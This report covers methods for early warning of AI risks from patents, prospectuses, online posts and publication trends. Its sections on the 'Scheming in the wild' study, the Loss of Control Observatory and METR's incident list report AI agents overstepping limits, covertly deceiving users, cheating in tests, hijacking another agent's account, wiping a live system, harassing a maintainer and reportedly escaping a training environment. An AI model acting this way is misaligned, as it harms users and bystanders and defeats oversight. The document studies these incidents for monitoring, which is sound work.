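Secrecy orders are much rarer. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that the Commissioner for Patents must withhold both the publication and the patent if the head of an interested government agency decides that publication would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,792 orders in effect in 2018, and the video *Your patent sucks* gives a more recent figure of 6,543. Only about 50 of the 600,000 applications filed each year end up under an order, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). That is about one in 12,000, too few to distort a count of AI patents. But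 an analyst looking for a single dangerous invention could miss it, because the orders cover the inventions officials considered most dangerous to publish.

### Four ways to find AI patents

A keyword search of patents, like one of papers, can miss relevant documents when the vocabulary changes. WIPO found 126 patent families on "autoregressive models" in 2023 and 557 in 2025, while families on large language models rose from 881 to over 14,100. Large language models are autoregressive by definition (they produce text one piece at a time, each based on what came before), so WIPO thinks applicants had switched to the newer term. An analyst searching only for the old term would have missed most of the growth.

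Classification codes avoid this problem because they do not depend on the applicant's wording. But *Owning the Intelligence* points out that codes lag behind new technology and that offices may apply them inconsistently. Someone searching for patents on self-improving AI is unlikely to find a code for it, and would have to combine a broad machine learning code with keywords.

An analyst could also search for patents that cite AI research, such as any of the 114 papers whose authors had built and run an improvement loop. As with papers, searching by citation can find relevant patents even when their wording differs. However, most of those 114 papers date from 2026, and a patent application filed in October 2026 may not become public until April 2028. Many patents also cite no research at all.

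Finally, an analyst can use a trained classifier. *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies* (D’Alessandro, 2025) describes one for learning and reasoning systems and another for robots and autonomous systems. D’Alessandro used characteristic phrases from AI papers to pick out clear examples of each kind of patent, added related patents as further examples and unrelated ones for contrast, and trained a language model on the result. Both classifiers had an F1 above 0.90. Since the examples came from phrase lists and automatic sampling, the score may be lower on patents labelled by people, as it was for Gong and colleagues.

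Gong and colleagues used several of these methods in sequence. They filtered a collection of nearly 100 million patents by code and keyword before applying their language models, and ended up with 2,356,204 AI patents from 1960 to 2020.

### Four definitions, and almost no agreement

The choice of method matters even more for patents than for papers. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applied four definitions of AI to all US patents granted from 1990 to 2019.

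The keyword definition searched the full text of patents for about 40 terms from an earlier study, such as "neural networks", "robot" and "computer vision". Four of the terms would have found most of the patents. The science definition counted any patent that cited an AI paper. WIPO's definition combined keywords with classification codes, and the USPTO's used a classifier trained to recognise eight areas of AI, including vision, speech, planning and hardware.

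| Definition | Patents | Growth 1990–99 | Growth 2000–09 | Growth 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 98% | 39% | 377% |
| Citations to AI papers | 178,004 | 669% | 132% | 91% |
| WIPO, keywords and codes | 158,652 | 238% | 121% | 302% |
| USPTO, classifier | 595,047 | 387% | 116% | 107% |

About 732,000 patents met at least one definition, but only 10,062, or 1.37%, met all four. That percentage slightly exaggerates the disagreement, because the keyword definition covered so few patents that the overlap could not have exceeded 7.4%, even if all of them had met the other three definitions. Still, more than four-fifths of the keyword patents failed to meet at least one other definition. The USPTO's classifier, by far the broadest of the four, left out about 137,000 patents that met another definition.

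Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what people mean by AI. Drug companies held about 17% of the patents that cite AI papers, but only about 1% of the patents on each of the other lists. Under the USPTO's definition, which includes many products that merely use AI, 16.6% of all US patents granted in 2019 were AI patents. The science definition can only cover patents that cite scientific work, and only about a third of the patents granted that year did.

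The growth columns are the most worrying for anyone who wants to use a trend as a warning. In the 1990s, patents citing AI papers grew fastest and those found by keyword grew slowest. In the 2010s, the order was reversed. An analyst using keywords in 2019 would have reported a sharp acceleration, while a colleague using citations would have reported a slowdown from the same patents. The colleague might even have doubted that anything special was happening, because patents citing AI papers grew by an average of 11% a year in the 2010s, compared with 8% for all US patents.

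AI's share of US patents rose under all four definitions, from 1–2% in the 1990s to between 3% and 17% in 2019, and IBM, Microsoft and Google were among the top five companies under each. An analyst can therefore have some confidence in a trend or ranking that appears under several definitions. However, Hötte and colleagues' data end in 2019, before ChatGPT, and the definitions may overlap more or less today.

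### One company can change the trend

Even with a fixed definition, a count can jump for reasons that have little to do with progress in AI. WIPO counted 18,862 generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. The Japanese investment company SoftBank had 2,985 families in total, nearly all published in 2025, so it accounted for about 16% of that increase. Japan's count rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, but without SoftBank it would have been roughly 850.

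The date of a jump is also easy to misread because patents are published well after they are filed. If most applicants waited the full 18 months, the families published in 2025 had priority dates between July 2023 and June 2024. WIPO sees the surge as a delayed result of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The doubling was therefore good evidence that companies had become more interested in generative AI a year or two earlier, but it came too late to be an early warning of developments in 2025.

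Counting by priority date instead gives the right year for each invention, but counts for the most recent 18 months are always incomplete. A chart of these counts will seem to show patenting collapsing at the end, even when it is still growing.

### What a patent is evidence of

A patent is reasonable evidence that somebody thought an idea was worth the cost of an application. It is weaker evidence that the idea works, because the applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a specialist to make it but doesn't have to build it first. Some companies also file defensive patents, mainly to stop rivals from patenting the same idea and using the patent against them, and they might do this for something they never intend to sell.

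An analyst can look for signs that a patent application reflects a serious project. Measured test results in the description suggest that somebody built a working version. Applications for the same invention in several countries suggest that the company expects to sell something. An application is also stronger evidence if the company files few of them, because it presumably chooses them more carefully. For example, an application on an agent that rewrites its own code would be weaker evidence from Google, which files hundreds of applications a year, than from a company that files seven.

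One common measure of a patent's importance is how often other patents cite it, but citations arrive too slowly for early warning. For AI patents granted in the 2010s, Hötte and colleagues found an average lag of more than four years before another patent cited them.

### What the leading AI companies have patented

The companies that build the most capable AI systems vary widely in how much they patent. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) and Digital Science's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* give US figures for 2025 from the patent-data company IFI Claims.

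| Company | US applications, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| Alibaba | 4 |
| xAI | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

These figures probably cover applications published in 2025, most of which the companies had filed in 2023 or 2024, although Axios describes them as applications filed in 2025. IFI Claims can only count public applications, and most of those filed in 2025 were still confidential when the story appeared in July 2026. xAI and DeepSeek may therefore have filed applications in 2025 even though their counts are zero.

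On these figures, Samsung had almost 100 times as many applications as Anthropic, although Anthropic's models are among the most capable in the world. Patent counts are a poor guide to which companies are at the frontier. IFI Claims told Axios that some companies file only a few defensive patents or rely more on trade secrets. WIPO suggests that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and on moving faster than its rivals.

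WIPO found 35 OpenAI filings worldwide as of late 2025, compared with 1,083 generative AI patent families for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 865 for Microsoft. PatentVest, a patent-analysis firm, counts 69 OpenAI families, including 49 of its own and 20 that came with two companies, Rain and Rockset.

WIPO and PatentVest agree on what OpenAI patents. WIPO lists methods for working with text and images together, writing code, generating images and editing text. PatentVest adds agents, memory and developer tools, and finds no patents on model design, pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or alignment. An analyst worried about self-improvement or loss of control would most want to read about these missing subjects.

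PatentVest also finds that the patents closely match OpenAI's products, from ChatGPT to the video generator Sora and agents that operate a computer. But a patent can give early warning only if it is published before the product launches, and applications are normally published 18 months after their priority date. OpenAI's own applications have priority dates from mid-2022 onwards, so the first would normally have become public around the end of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT. None could have warned the public about ChatGPT unless the company had asked for early publication. For later products, the patent would need a priority date more than 18 months before the launch, and nobody appears to have tested systematically how often this happened.

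Agents are a more promising subject, because companies with large portfolios patent them too. US applications on agents rose 40% in 2025, and IFI Claims called the rise in generative and agentic AI applications "potentially a clue worth keeping an eye on". Nvidia had the most agent applications with 128, followed by Microsoft with 112 and Google with 91. But many of the agents were already on sale by the time anyone could count these applications.

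### Eighteen months at the present pace

Competition between the leading companies leaves little time for a patent to appear before the model that uses it. In the autumn of 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reported that Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 the week before, after OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a company releases a new frontier model every three months, and the first uses a training method that the company has just applied to patent.

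| Month | The company | The analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Files an application on the method | Finds nothing |
| 3 | Releases a model that uses it | Finds nothing in patent data, but can test the model |
| 6 to 15 | Releases four more models | Still finds nothing in patent data |
| 18 | Releases a sixth model | Can read the application on the patent office's website |
| 18 to 24 | Releases up to two more | Finds the application in PATSTAT after its next half-yearly update |

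The application becomes public 15 months after the first model that uses the method. It may still be worth reading, because the company may never have explained the method anywhere else. But it provides no lead time. It would do so only if the company took more than 18 months to turn the invention into something people know about, or more than 24 if the analyst relies on PATSTAT.

### Where patents can still come early

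Robots often take that long. If a company files an application on a robot in month 0 and starts selling it in month 48, an analyst has up to 30 months of lead time, or at least 24 with PATSTAT. Robot makers also have more reason to patent than software companies, since a competitor can buy the robot and take it apart. The leading applicants in D'Alessandro's rankings include the industrial robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, the carmakers Toyota, Honda and Ford, and the self-driving companies Waymo and Zoox. An analyst worried about autonomous weapons could watch for inventions in these fields that also have military uses, though such inventions are more likely to be under secrecy orders.

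AI chips also take years to design and manufacture. A patent on a new kind of chip might show that cheaper computing is coming, which would matter for every danger that depends on large training runs. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had 497 generative AI patent families by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them published in the previous two years. These include software and model designs, so an analyst interested in hardware would have to use classification codes to pick out the hardware patents.

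Patent searches can also find surveillance uses that researchers left out of their papers, because applicants often list many possible uses to make a patent broader. An analyst could start with papers on recognising faces or following a person from one camera to another, then find the patents that cite them. People would label a sample of these patents by whether the invention collects information about human beings, and whether the description proposes using it to identify or follow them. They would need to read beyond the claims, because a "tracked object" in a claim may be a parcel or a pedestrian. A patent would show only that somebody had proposed the use, so the analyst would need other records to find out whether anyone had bought the system.

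Patents are least useful for detecting deliberate misuse by people acting in secret, since a criminal planning a cyberattack has no reason to apply for one. They are also unlikely to reveal loss of control, because companies patent what they want their systems to do. For biological weapons, an analyst might watch patents on AI that designs molecules, genes or proteins. WIPO counted 523 such patent families in 2023, 397 in 2024 and 766 in 2025. Most are presumably for developing medicines, so the analyst would have to read them to find any that could also help someone make a toxin or a virus.

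## What news, code and online posts add

Papers and patents rarely show how an AI system behaves once people are using it. A programmer whose AI agent ignores an order to stop may post a screenshot within minutes, while a paper about the same problem could take months. Other web pages record steps companies take before they have results to publish, such as hiring people and buying computing power.

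| Source | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users' posts | How released systems behave in ordinary use | Users may misunderstand, exaggerate or invent |
| Job advertisements | Which skills a company wants | The company may never fill the post, and the page may soon disappear |
| Contracts and planning notices | How much computing power a company will have, and when | They rarely give the purpose |
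| Code repositories | Working software, usually with the date of each change | Companies keep much of their code private |
| Company reports and legal filings | Internal figures that outsiders could not collect | The company chooses much of what to include |

Either party to a contract may disclose it. In June 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but its draft prospectus was still confidential. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) compiled what was already public, including a reported contract with xAI for $1.25 billion of computing power a month. SpaceX had disclosed the contract in its own filing. Anthropic's filing became public nearly five months later. By then the arrangement had grown to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was delivered, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

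An analyst watching one company should therefore search for its name in other companies' filings too. But the contract shows only that Anthropic would have much more computing power, which it could use to train a more capable model or to serve more customers.

### A wider search can look like growth

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, has published two surveys of projects that aim to build general AI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries after what its abstract calls a "thorough search". The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 72 projects in 37 countries.

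Both surveys used papers, project websites, news articles and other web pages. The 2020 team also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies and their investors, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Readers of the first survey suggested further projects. The team then used everything it had found to recount the projects that had been active in 2017.

| | Found by the 2017 survey | Found by the 2020 survey |
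|---|---|---|
| Projects active in 2017 | 45 | 70 |
| Projects active in 2020 | – | 72 |

The number of projects grew by about 3% in three years, with 13 ending and 15 starting. Comparing the two headline figures would give growth of 60%. Nearly all of the apparent growth came from better searching, although some of the 25 extra projects may have been easier to find in 2020 because people had written more about them by then.

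Projects in the 2020 survey tended to be smaller than those in the 2017 survey, more of them were in private companies, and fewer shared their code. Such projects probably publish fewer papers, so finding them requires searching company databases and websites. GCRI treats its count of 72 projects as a minimum. It also warns that what a project publishes about itself may be incomplete, since companies seldom gave profit as a goal, though many presumably wanted it.

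### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, the most ambitious search of online posts so far, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for AI systems scheming, or covertly pursuing unintended goals. They collected posts from X (formerly Twitter) between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the study.

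They wanted evidence of what an AI system had actually done, so they collected only posts with an image, which might be a screenshot, or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. Their query had this structure:

`mention of AI AND (word about scheming OR expression of surprise or alarm) AND (image OR chatbot link)`

The team included the expressions of surprise or alarm to find users who describe strange behaviour without calling it deception. These expressions also brought in many irrelevant posts, which the team removed in stages.

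| Stage | Done by | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Search of X | Keyword query | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screen | A fast, cheap language model | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring from 0 to 9, keeping 5 and above | Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic | 895 posts |
| Merging posts about the same incident | Software that compares texts, with a check by hand of 14 widely shared incidents | 698 incidents |

The instructions for the first screen were to keep a post when in doubt. For scoring, however, Opus was instructed to choose the lower of two possible scores and to assume an ordinary error if it was unsure. A post scored 5 if it had clear evidence of a hidden or unwanted action and innocent explanations were less likely, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about its credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8.

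The study's abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but they had only passed the first screen, and some may have contained no conversation. Not all of the 698 incidents were scheming. The team included behaviour that was either covert or unwanted, so an agent that openly ignored an instruction could count.

In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, charting software with about 130 million downloads a month. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly tell it to do anything like this. The volunteer also wrote his own account, so there is more evidence for this incident than one screenshot.

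Other incidents are harder to interpret. One agent lost its access to a chat service and took over another agent's account to keep posting. In a separate case, an agent wiped out a live system containing two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that in many of the more harmful cases, the AI could have misunderstood its instructions. In several cases, part of the evidence is the AI's confession after the user confronted it. A language model can make up a plausible motive, so an analyst should give more weight to what the system did than to its explanation.

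Screenshots can also be fake. Links to shared conversations are harder to forge, but most agents work outside a chatbot, so these links don't cover them. The team told Opus to mark down jokes, advertisements and implausible stories, but acknowledges that some inauthentic reports probably remain.

### How accurate was the scoring?

Two people scored 52 posts to test the method. Their agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements, was 0.70. Nine language models then scored the same posts. Opus agreed most closely with the people's combined scores, at 0.77.

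This is encouraging, but it does not mean that Opus was more reliable than a person, because two people's average is steadier than one person's score and so easier to agree with. The team also chose Opus because it did best on these 52 posts, so it might do slightly worse on others.

The larger problem is that only 895 of the 183,420 posts, about one in 205, scored 5 or more. If Opus wrongly gave such a score to just 0.25% of irrelevant posts, about 460 of the 895 would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. Even if Opus had made no errors on those 52, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%, by the rule of three.

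People read some of the incidents, but mostly those with high scores or behaviours of particular interest. Reading a random 200 of the 516 incidents that scored 5 would have tested the total better, because incidents with that score are the doubtful ones.

### Why did the number of incidents rise?

The team found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last. They compared this increase with two broader counts to see whether people were simply posting more about AI.

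| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

A constant rate of scoring mistakes cannot explain the rise. The number of posts to score grew 1.7-fold, so even if all 65 incidents in the first month were mistakes, the same error rate would have produced only about 112 of the 319 incidents in the last month.

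The number of incidents that a search finds depends on four things:

Incidents found = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that users post × share of those posts that the search catches

The number of posts about problems with AI agents depends on how much people use the agents and how likely they are to post, as well as on how often the agents misbehave. If people used agents three times as much by March and were 1.6 times as likely to post about a problem, the count would be 4.8 times as high even if the agents misbehaved at the same rate as before.

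Use of AI agents almost certainly increased during the study. OpenClaw, a free program for running personal agents, came out in November 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released more capable agents in the same period. Nobody outside the companies knows how much people used them, and because OpenClaw is open-source, even its makers may not know how much it was used. An analyst could address this by tracking the number of reports about a single version of a model. If that number keeps rising while the model stays the same, the cause is probably more use or more attention, though the analyst would still have to watch for changes to the software around the model.

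Increased attention is harder to rule out as an explanation than the table suggests. Total posts rose only 1.7-fold, but users could have learned from a few widely shared incidents to recognise this behaviour and attach good screenshots. Posts showing an agent making an ordinary mistake would be a closer comparison than total posts. If those also rose about fivefold, a change in agents' behaviour would explain little of the increase.

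Changes in collection could have contributed too. The query included the names of AI products. If the team wrote that list late in the study, it would contain products that nobody could have mentioned in October. Users also delete posts, so anyone who collects October's posts in March will find fewer than were published. X can change the price of its data or limit what programs may collect, which could produce a sudden fall in the count. An analyst should save a dated copy of each post on the day it appears.

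Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the increase. Their figures are good evidence that many more people were reporting such behaviour, and weaker evidence that AI systems had become more inclined to it. Greater use seems the most likely main cause. An increase caused by greater use would still matter, because more incidents can do more damage even if each agent is no worse than before.

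### Was July 2026 a record?

The team's search became the Loss of Control Observatory, which still monitors X. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, the observatory found 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 in the year so far.

July may not have been a record, although several stories, including The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), treated it as one. The original study found 319 incidents in its last month, or 10.0 a day over 32 days, compared with 9.9 a day in July. If the two counts used the same method, July only returned to the level of late winter. If the 1,664 incidents run to the end of July, the average from January to May was 240 a month. In that case, July was about a quarter above that average, and incidents nearly doubled from June to July mostly because June was unusually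 quiet.

Users might also have paid more attention in July because of an incident that month. About 700 AI agents reportedly escaped from an OpenAI training environment and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble weeks earlier, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*, but ordinary users could not have posted about those signs.

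The observatory probably misses most incidents, because it depends on users posting about them. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) notes that most of the year's reports came from software developers. In one report the observatory collected, an OpenClaw agent in Australia removed another person from the waiting list for a popular gym class, without telling its user, so that the user could have the place.

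News stories about the July figures also show how easily the same information can be counted more than once. The News International published a second article, *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), half an hour after the first. The Chinese headline misstates July's increase as 93.76%, though the text below it gives the correct 93.67%. A program that counted articles would record a burst of alarming news in several countries, even though all of it came from a single organisation's count.

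### Incidents in the news and in company reports

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news stories. Its single entry for the July figures, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, covers more than 300 incidents on X. This is a reasonable way to organise news, but it means the number of entries does not measure how often AI systems misbehave. Software wrote the entry's explanation, which lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms. A reader could easily mistake that for physical injury.

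News editors favour stories with victims, novelty or a lot of money at stake, so a coding agent that quietly exceeds its permissions is unlikely to be reported. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, another collection that draws heavily on news, contained only a small fraction of their incidents. They also complain that a database may take weeks to add a report, while somebody trying to stop a dangerous agent might need to know within minutes.

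METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 cases in which an agent clearly and deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR saw 18 of these in its own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. METR found the other 24 by having a language-model agent search public documents and keeping each incident that had enough detail.

Of these 24, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. A chart of these incidents by company would make Anthropic's models look by far the worst, but that may only be because Anthropic published more detail. METR also found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and left out many of the less interesting ones. The total of 44 is therefore not useful for measuring a trend.

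The collection is much better for judging how serious the known cases are. METR scored each one for how far the agent exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide this. In five cases, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. A first public report of an agent doing either would be a stronger warning than ten more incidents like these. However, METR cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld something much worse.

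### A warning in a prospectus

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a legal document that it had met its own threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Companies that want to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes the risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, carries a standard cover notice that its information "is not complete and may be changed". Anthropic filed amended versions on 2 and 10 November.

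The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most capable models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet it is to observe or expect as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise make in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to speed progress further. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to monitor its own research more closely and do more work on security.

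Zinner compared the three versions of the relevant paragraph. Here are two queries tried on some of the key words from each.

| Filed | Key words | `"recursive self-improvement"` | `threshold NEAR/5 (meet OR met OR exceed*)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October | "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development until after" | – | – |
| 2 November | "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold" | – | Match |
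| 10 November | "made a determination that we have met this threshold" | – | Match |

None of these passages contains the obvious phrase. It does appear elsewhere in the prospectus, as quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), so a query for it would have returned the document, but the analyst would still have had to find the important sentence among 93 pages of risks.

The second query finds the right sentences, but it matches Anthropic's denial as readily as its later announcement. It would probably also match passages about shareholders' voting rights. No keyword query can find a sentence that has been removed. Anthropic removed its denial of 2 November on 10 November, and that denial was as informative as anything the company added.

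Monitoring each company's filings would be better than searching for particular words. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so an analyst can set an alert for all their filings, have software compare each version with the last, and read every changed sentence. Financial analysts already work this way. *Anthropic's S-1*, in the National Law Review, describes comparing a company's confidential drafts with its public filing to find changes that regulators may have asked for.

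The comparison also helps separate evidence from routine warnings. A company selling shares must disclose its risks, and Anthropic listed 88, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A general warning that AI could be catastrophic would probably have appeared however fast Anthropic's research was going, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A change within eight days from "may imminently meet" a threshold to "have met" it is much stronger evidence.

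Sceptics can reply that a prospectus is also an advertisement, and a company might like investors to think its AI is about to improve itself. Investors can sue over misleading statements, which should discourage invention, but Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and on its expectations for future models, and outsiders cannot easily check those expectations. In the system card for its latest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall pace. But an analyst who found only the system card could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

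Outside evidence supports the announcement. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. These figures come from the blogger thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

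The filings gave very little lead time over the news. IT之家 reported the 2 November amendment the next day, and Zinner wrote about the second one two days after it appeared. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, so anyone watching only the company's news page would have missed it. Earlier drafts could not have helped at the time. Anthropic had submitted the first one confidentially on 1 June, and such drafts normally become public only shortly before a company starts presenting its shares to investors.

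An ordinary company report gave earlier warning. In August, Anthropic published a risk report in which it put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the unredacted version that the figure was 1.97. An analyst could tell from the public wording alone which number to watch, more than two months before the prospectus was amended to say that Anthropic had reached its threshold.

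## Telling an early signal from ordinary growth

A count of papers or posts on a topic can rise for reasons unrelated to a new danger. The database may have added journals. AI research as a whole may be growing, and the topic with it. A word may have become fashionable, so people use it for work they were already doing. Language models also make papers quicker to write, so the same amount of research can produce more of them. An analyst has to allow for these causes before calling an increase an early signal.

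### Comparing like with like

The first correction is to measure a topic's share of all records instead of its count. In an invented example, a database receives twice as many AI papers as it did two years earlier.

| | Two years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers added in the quarter | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Papers on the topic | 40 | 80 |
| Share | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The count has doubled, but the topic attracts no larger a share of the field's attention than before, so the increase isn't evidence that anything has changed within the topic. The count still matters for some questions, because twice as many groups working on something dangerous are harder to watch.

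The two measures can differ widely in real data. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, a June 2026 study, counts papers accepted at five leading AI conferences. The yearly total grew from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. Dividing the study's topic counts by the yearly totals gives these shares.

| Topic | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 2017 to 2025 | 138 to 1,202 | 5.6% to 6.1% |
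| Language models, 2023 to 2025 | 944 to 3,720 | 7.8% to 18.8% |
| Diffusion models, 2022 to 2024 | 128 to 1,696 | 1.5% to 11.8% |
| Diffusion models, 2024 to 2025 | 1,696 to 2,101 | 11.8% to 10.6% |

The number of papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, grew almost ninefold, but their share of all papers in the field barely rose. The number of papers on diffusion models, the usual design for image generators, was still increasing in 2025, although their share had begun to fall.

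A term's share of all papers can rise just because the term has become fashionable, and a comparison topic can help detect this. In the arXiv search for "recursive self-improvement", matching papers appeared about six times as often in early October 2026 as in July and August. arXiv as a whole did not grow sixfold in three months, so its growth explains very little of the increase. An analyst could also count papers that describe automated improvement loops without using the phrase. If those were already common in 2025, the phrase has probably spread faster than the work.

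The sources should also stay the same throughout the comparison, but databases revise their old records. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, studied PubMed, the main free index of medical papers. Updates issued by October 2026 had replaced 1.3 million records in that year's standard copy and added 1.2 million. PubMed also moved from human to automated indexing around 2022, so a jump in the use of an index term around that year may come from the new procedure. An analyst can save a dated copy of the data and run every comparison on it.

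AI-written papers are the hardest to correct for. If language models speed up every topic equally, measuring each topic's share of all papers corrects for the effect, but they probably help more with surveys and computer experiments than with laboratory work. Counting research groups instead of papers should reduce the distortion.

Finally, the analyst needs to know how much a count varies when the topic's share of papers isn't changing. If the true share is 0.2%, then 40,000 papers should include about 80 on the topic. The standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected count, here about 9, so 95% of such quarters would have between 62 and 98. If the analyst only has an estimate of the share, based on the 40 papers in the earlier quarter, the range is more like 50 to 110. Conference deadlines add further variation, so several years of past data make a much better baseline than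 a single quarter. An analyst who watches 200 topics should expect about five to exceed the upper limit each quarter by chance.

### Burst detection

Burst detection, which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg introduced in 2002, is a method for finding periods when a topic is unusually common. It treats the topic as always being in either an ordinary state, with its usual share of papers, or a burst state, with a higher share that the analyst sets in advance.

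Say a database receives 10,000 papers a quarter, the usual share is 0.2%, and a burst means double that. The ordinary state predicts 20 papers on the topic and the burst state predicts 40. For an actual count of k, the evidence in favour of a burst is about

k × ln 2 − 20

Positive scores are evidence for the burst state and negative scores for the ordinary one. The software also applies a penalty, here 5, each time it switches the topic into the burst state, so that one odd quarter does not set off an alert. It then picks the sequence of states with the best total score.

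| Quarter | Papers on the topic | Evidence for a burst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 22 | −4.8 |
| 3 | 33 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 34 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 21 | −5.4 |

Quarters 3 and 4 each score less than the penalty of 6, but their combined score is higher, so the software marks both as a burst. It can do this only after quarter 4, so the analyst loses three months of lead time. A lower penalty would give earlier alerts but also more false ones.

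### Growth curves

Many topics grow slowly, then quickly, then level off. The usual formula for this S-shaped curve is

N = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where N is the number of papers in year t, K is the ceiling, r is the speed of growth and m is the year when the count reaches half the ceiling. An analyst fits the curve to past counts and reads off the future ones.

The early part of the curve looks the same whether the ceiling is low or high. Conference papers on diffusion models rose from 128 in 2022 to 757 in 2023. Growth at that pace would have produced about 4,500 papers in 2024, but there were 1,696. A fitted curve gives a decent estimate of the ceiling only once growth has started to slow, and by then everybody in the field knows about the topic. Growth curves are more useful for early warning in established topics, where a sudden departure from the curve suggests that something has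 changed.

### Measures of novelty

Other researchers try to measure how new the work is. The disruption index is based on what later papers cite. Suppose that of ten later papers, six cite a given paper but none of its references, two cite both the paper and its references, and two cite only the references. The score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A high score suggests that people treat the paper as a fresh start. The index is slow because later citations take time to accumulate. Another measure is based on whether a paper's reference list combines journals that seldom appear together, and it can be calculated as soon as the paper is available.

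Gracia averaged both measures over the papers on each topic and found that neither identified growing topics better than chance. Gracia suggests this is because the measures describe individual papers, and a paper on a fast-growing topic can still be routine.

A simpler measure, called activeness, is the share of all papers on a topic that appeared in the last few years. If a topic has 500 papers since 1996 and 450 of them date from the last three years, its activeness is 90%. Activeness also needs a baseline. Of all the papers that the five AI conferences accepted from 2017 to 2025, 57% came from the last three years, so a topic that grew at the same rate as the conferences over that period would score 57%.

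### The European Commission's weak signals

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, uses activeness to search for what it calls weak signals of new technologies. Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini (2025), in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies*, describe the process behind its 2024 list:

1. Software extracts words and phrases from about 11 million Scopus records from 2015 to 2021.
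2. It searches Scopus for each phrase and collects the matching papers since 1996.
3. It ranks the phrases by activeness.
4. Software and staff remove very small sets, spelling mistakes, conference names and sets whose papers have little in common.
5. Staff write a better query for each remaining phrase, add patents from PATSTAT and EU research grants, and check whether an old technology has simply acquired a new name.

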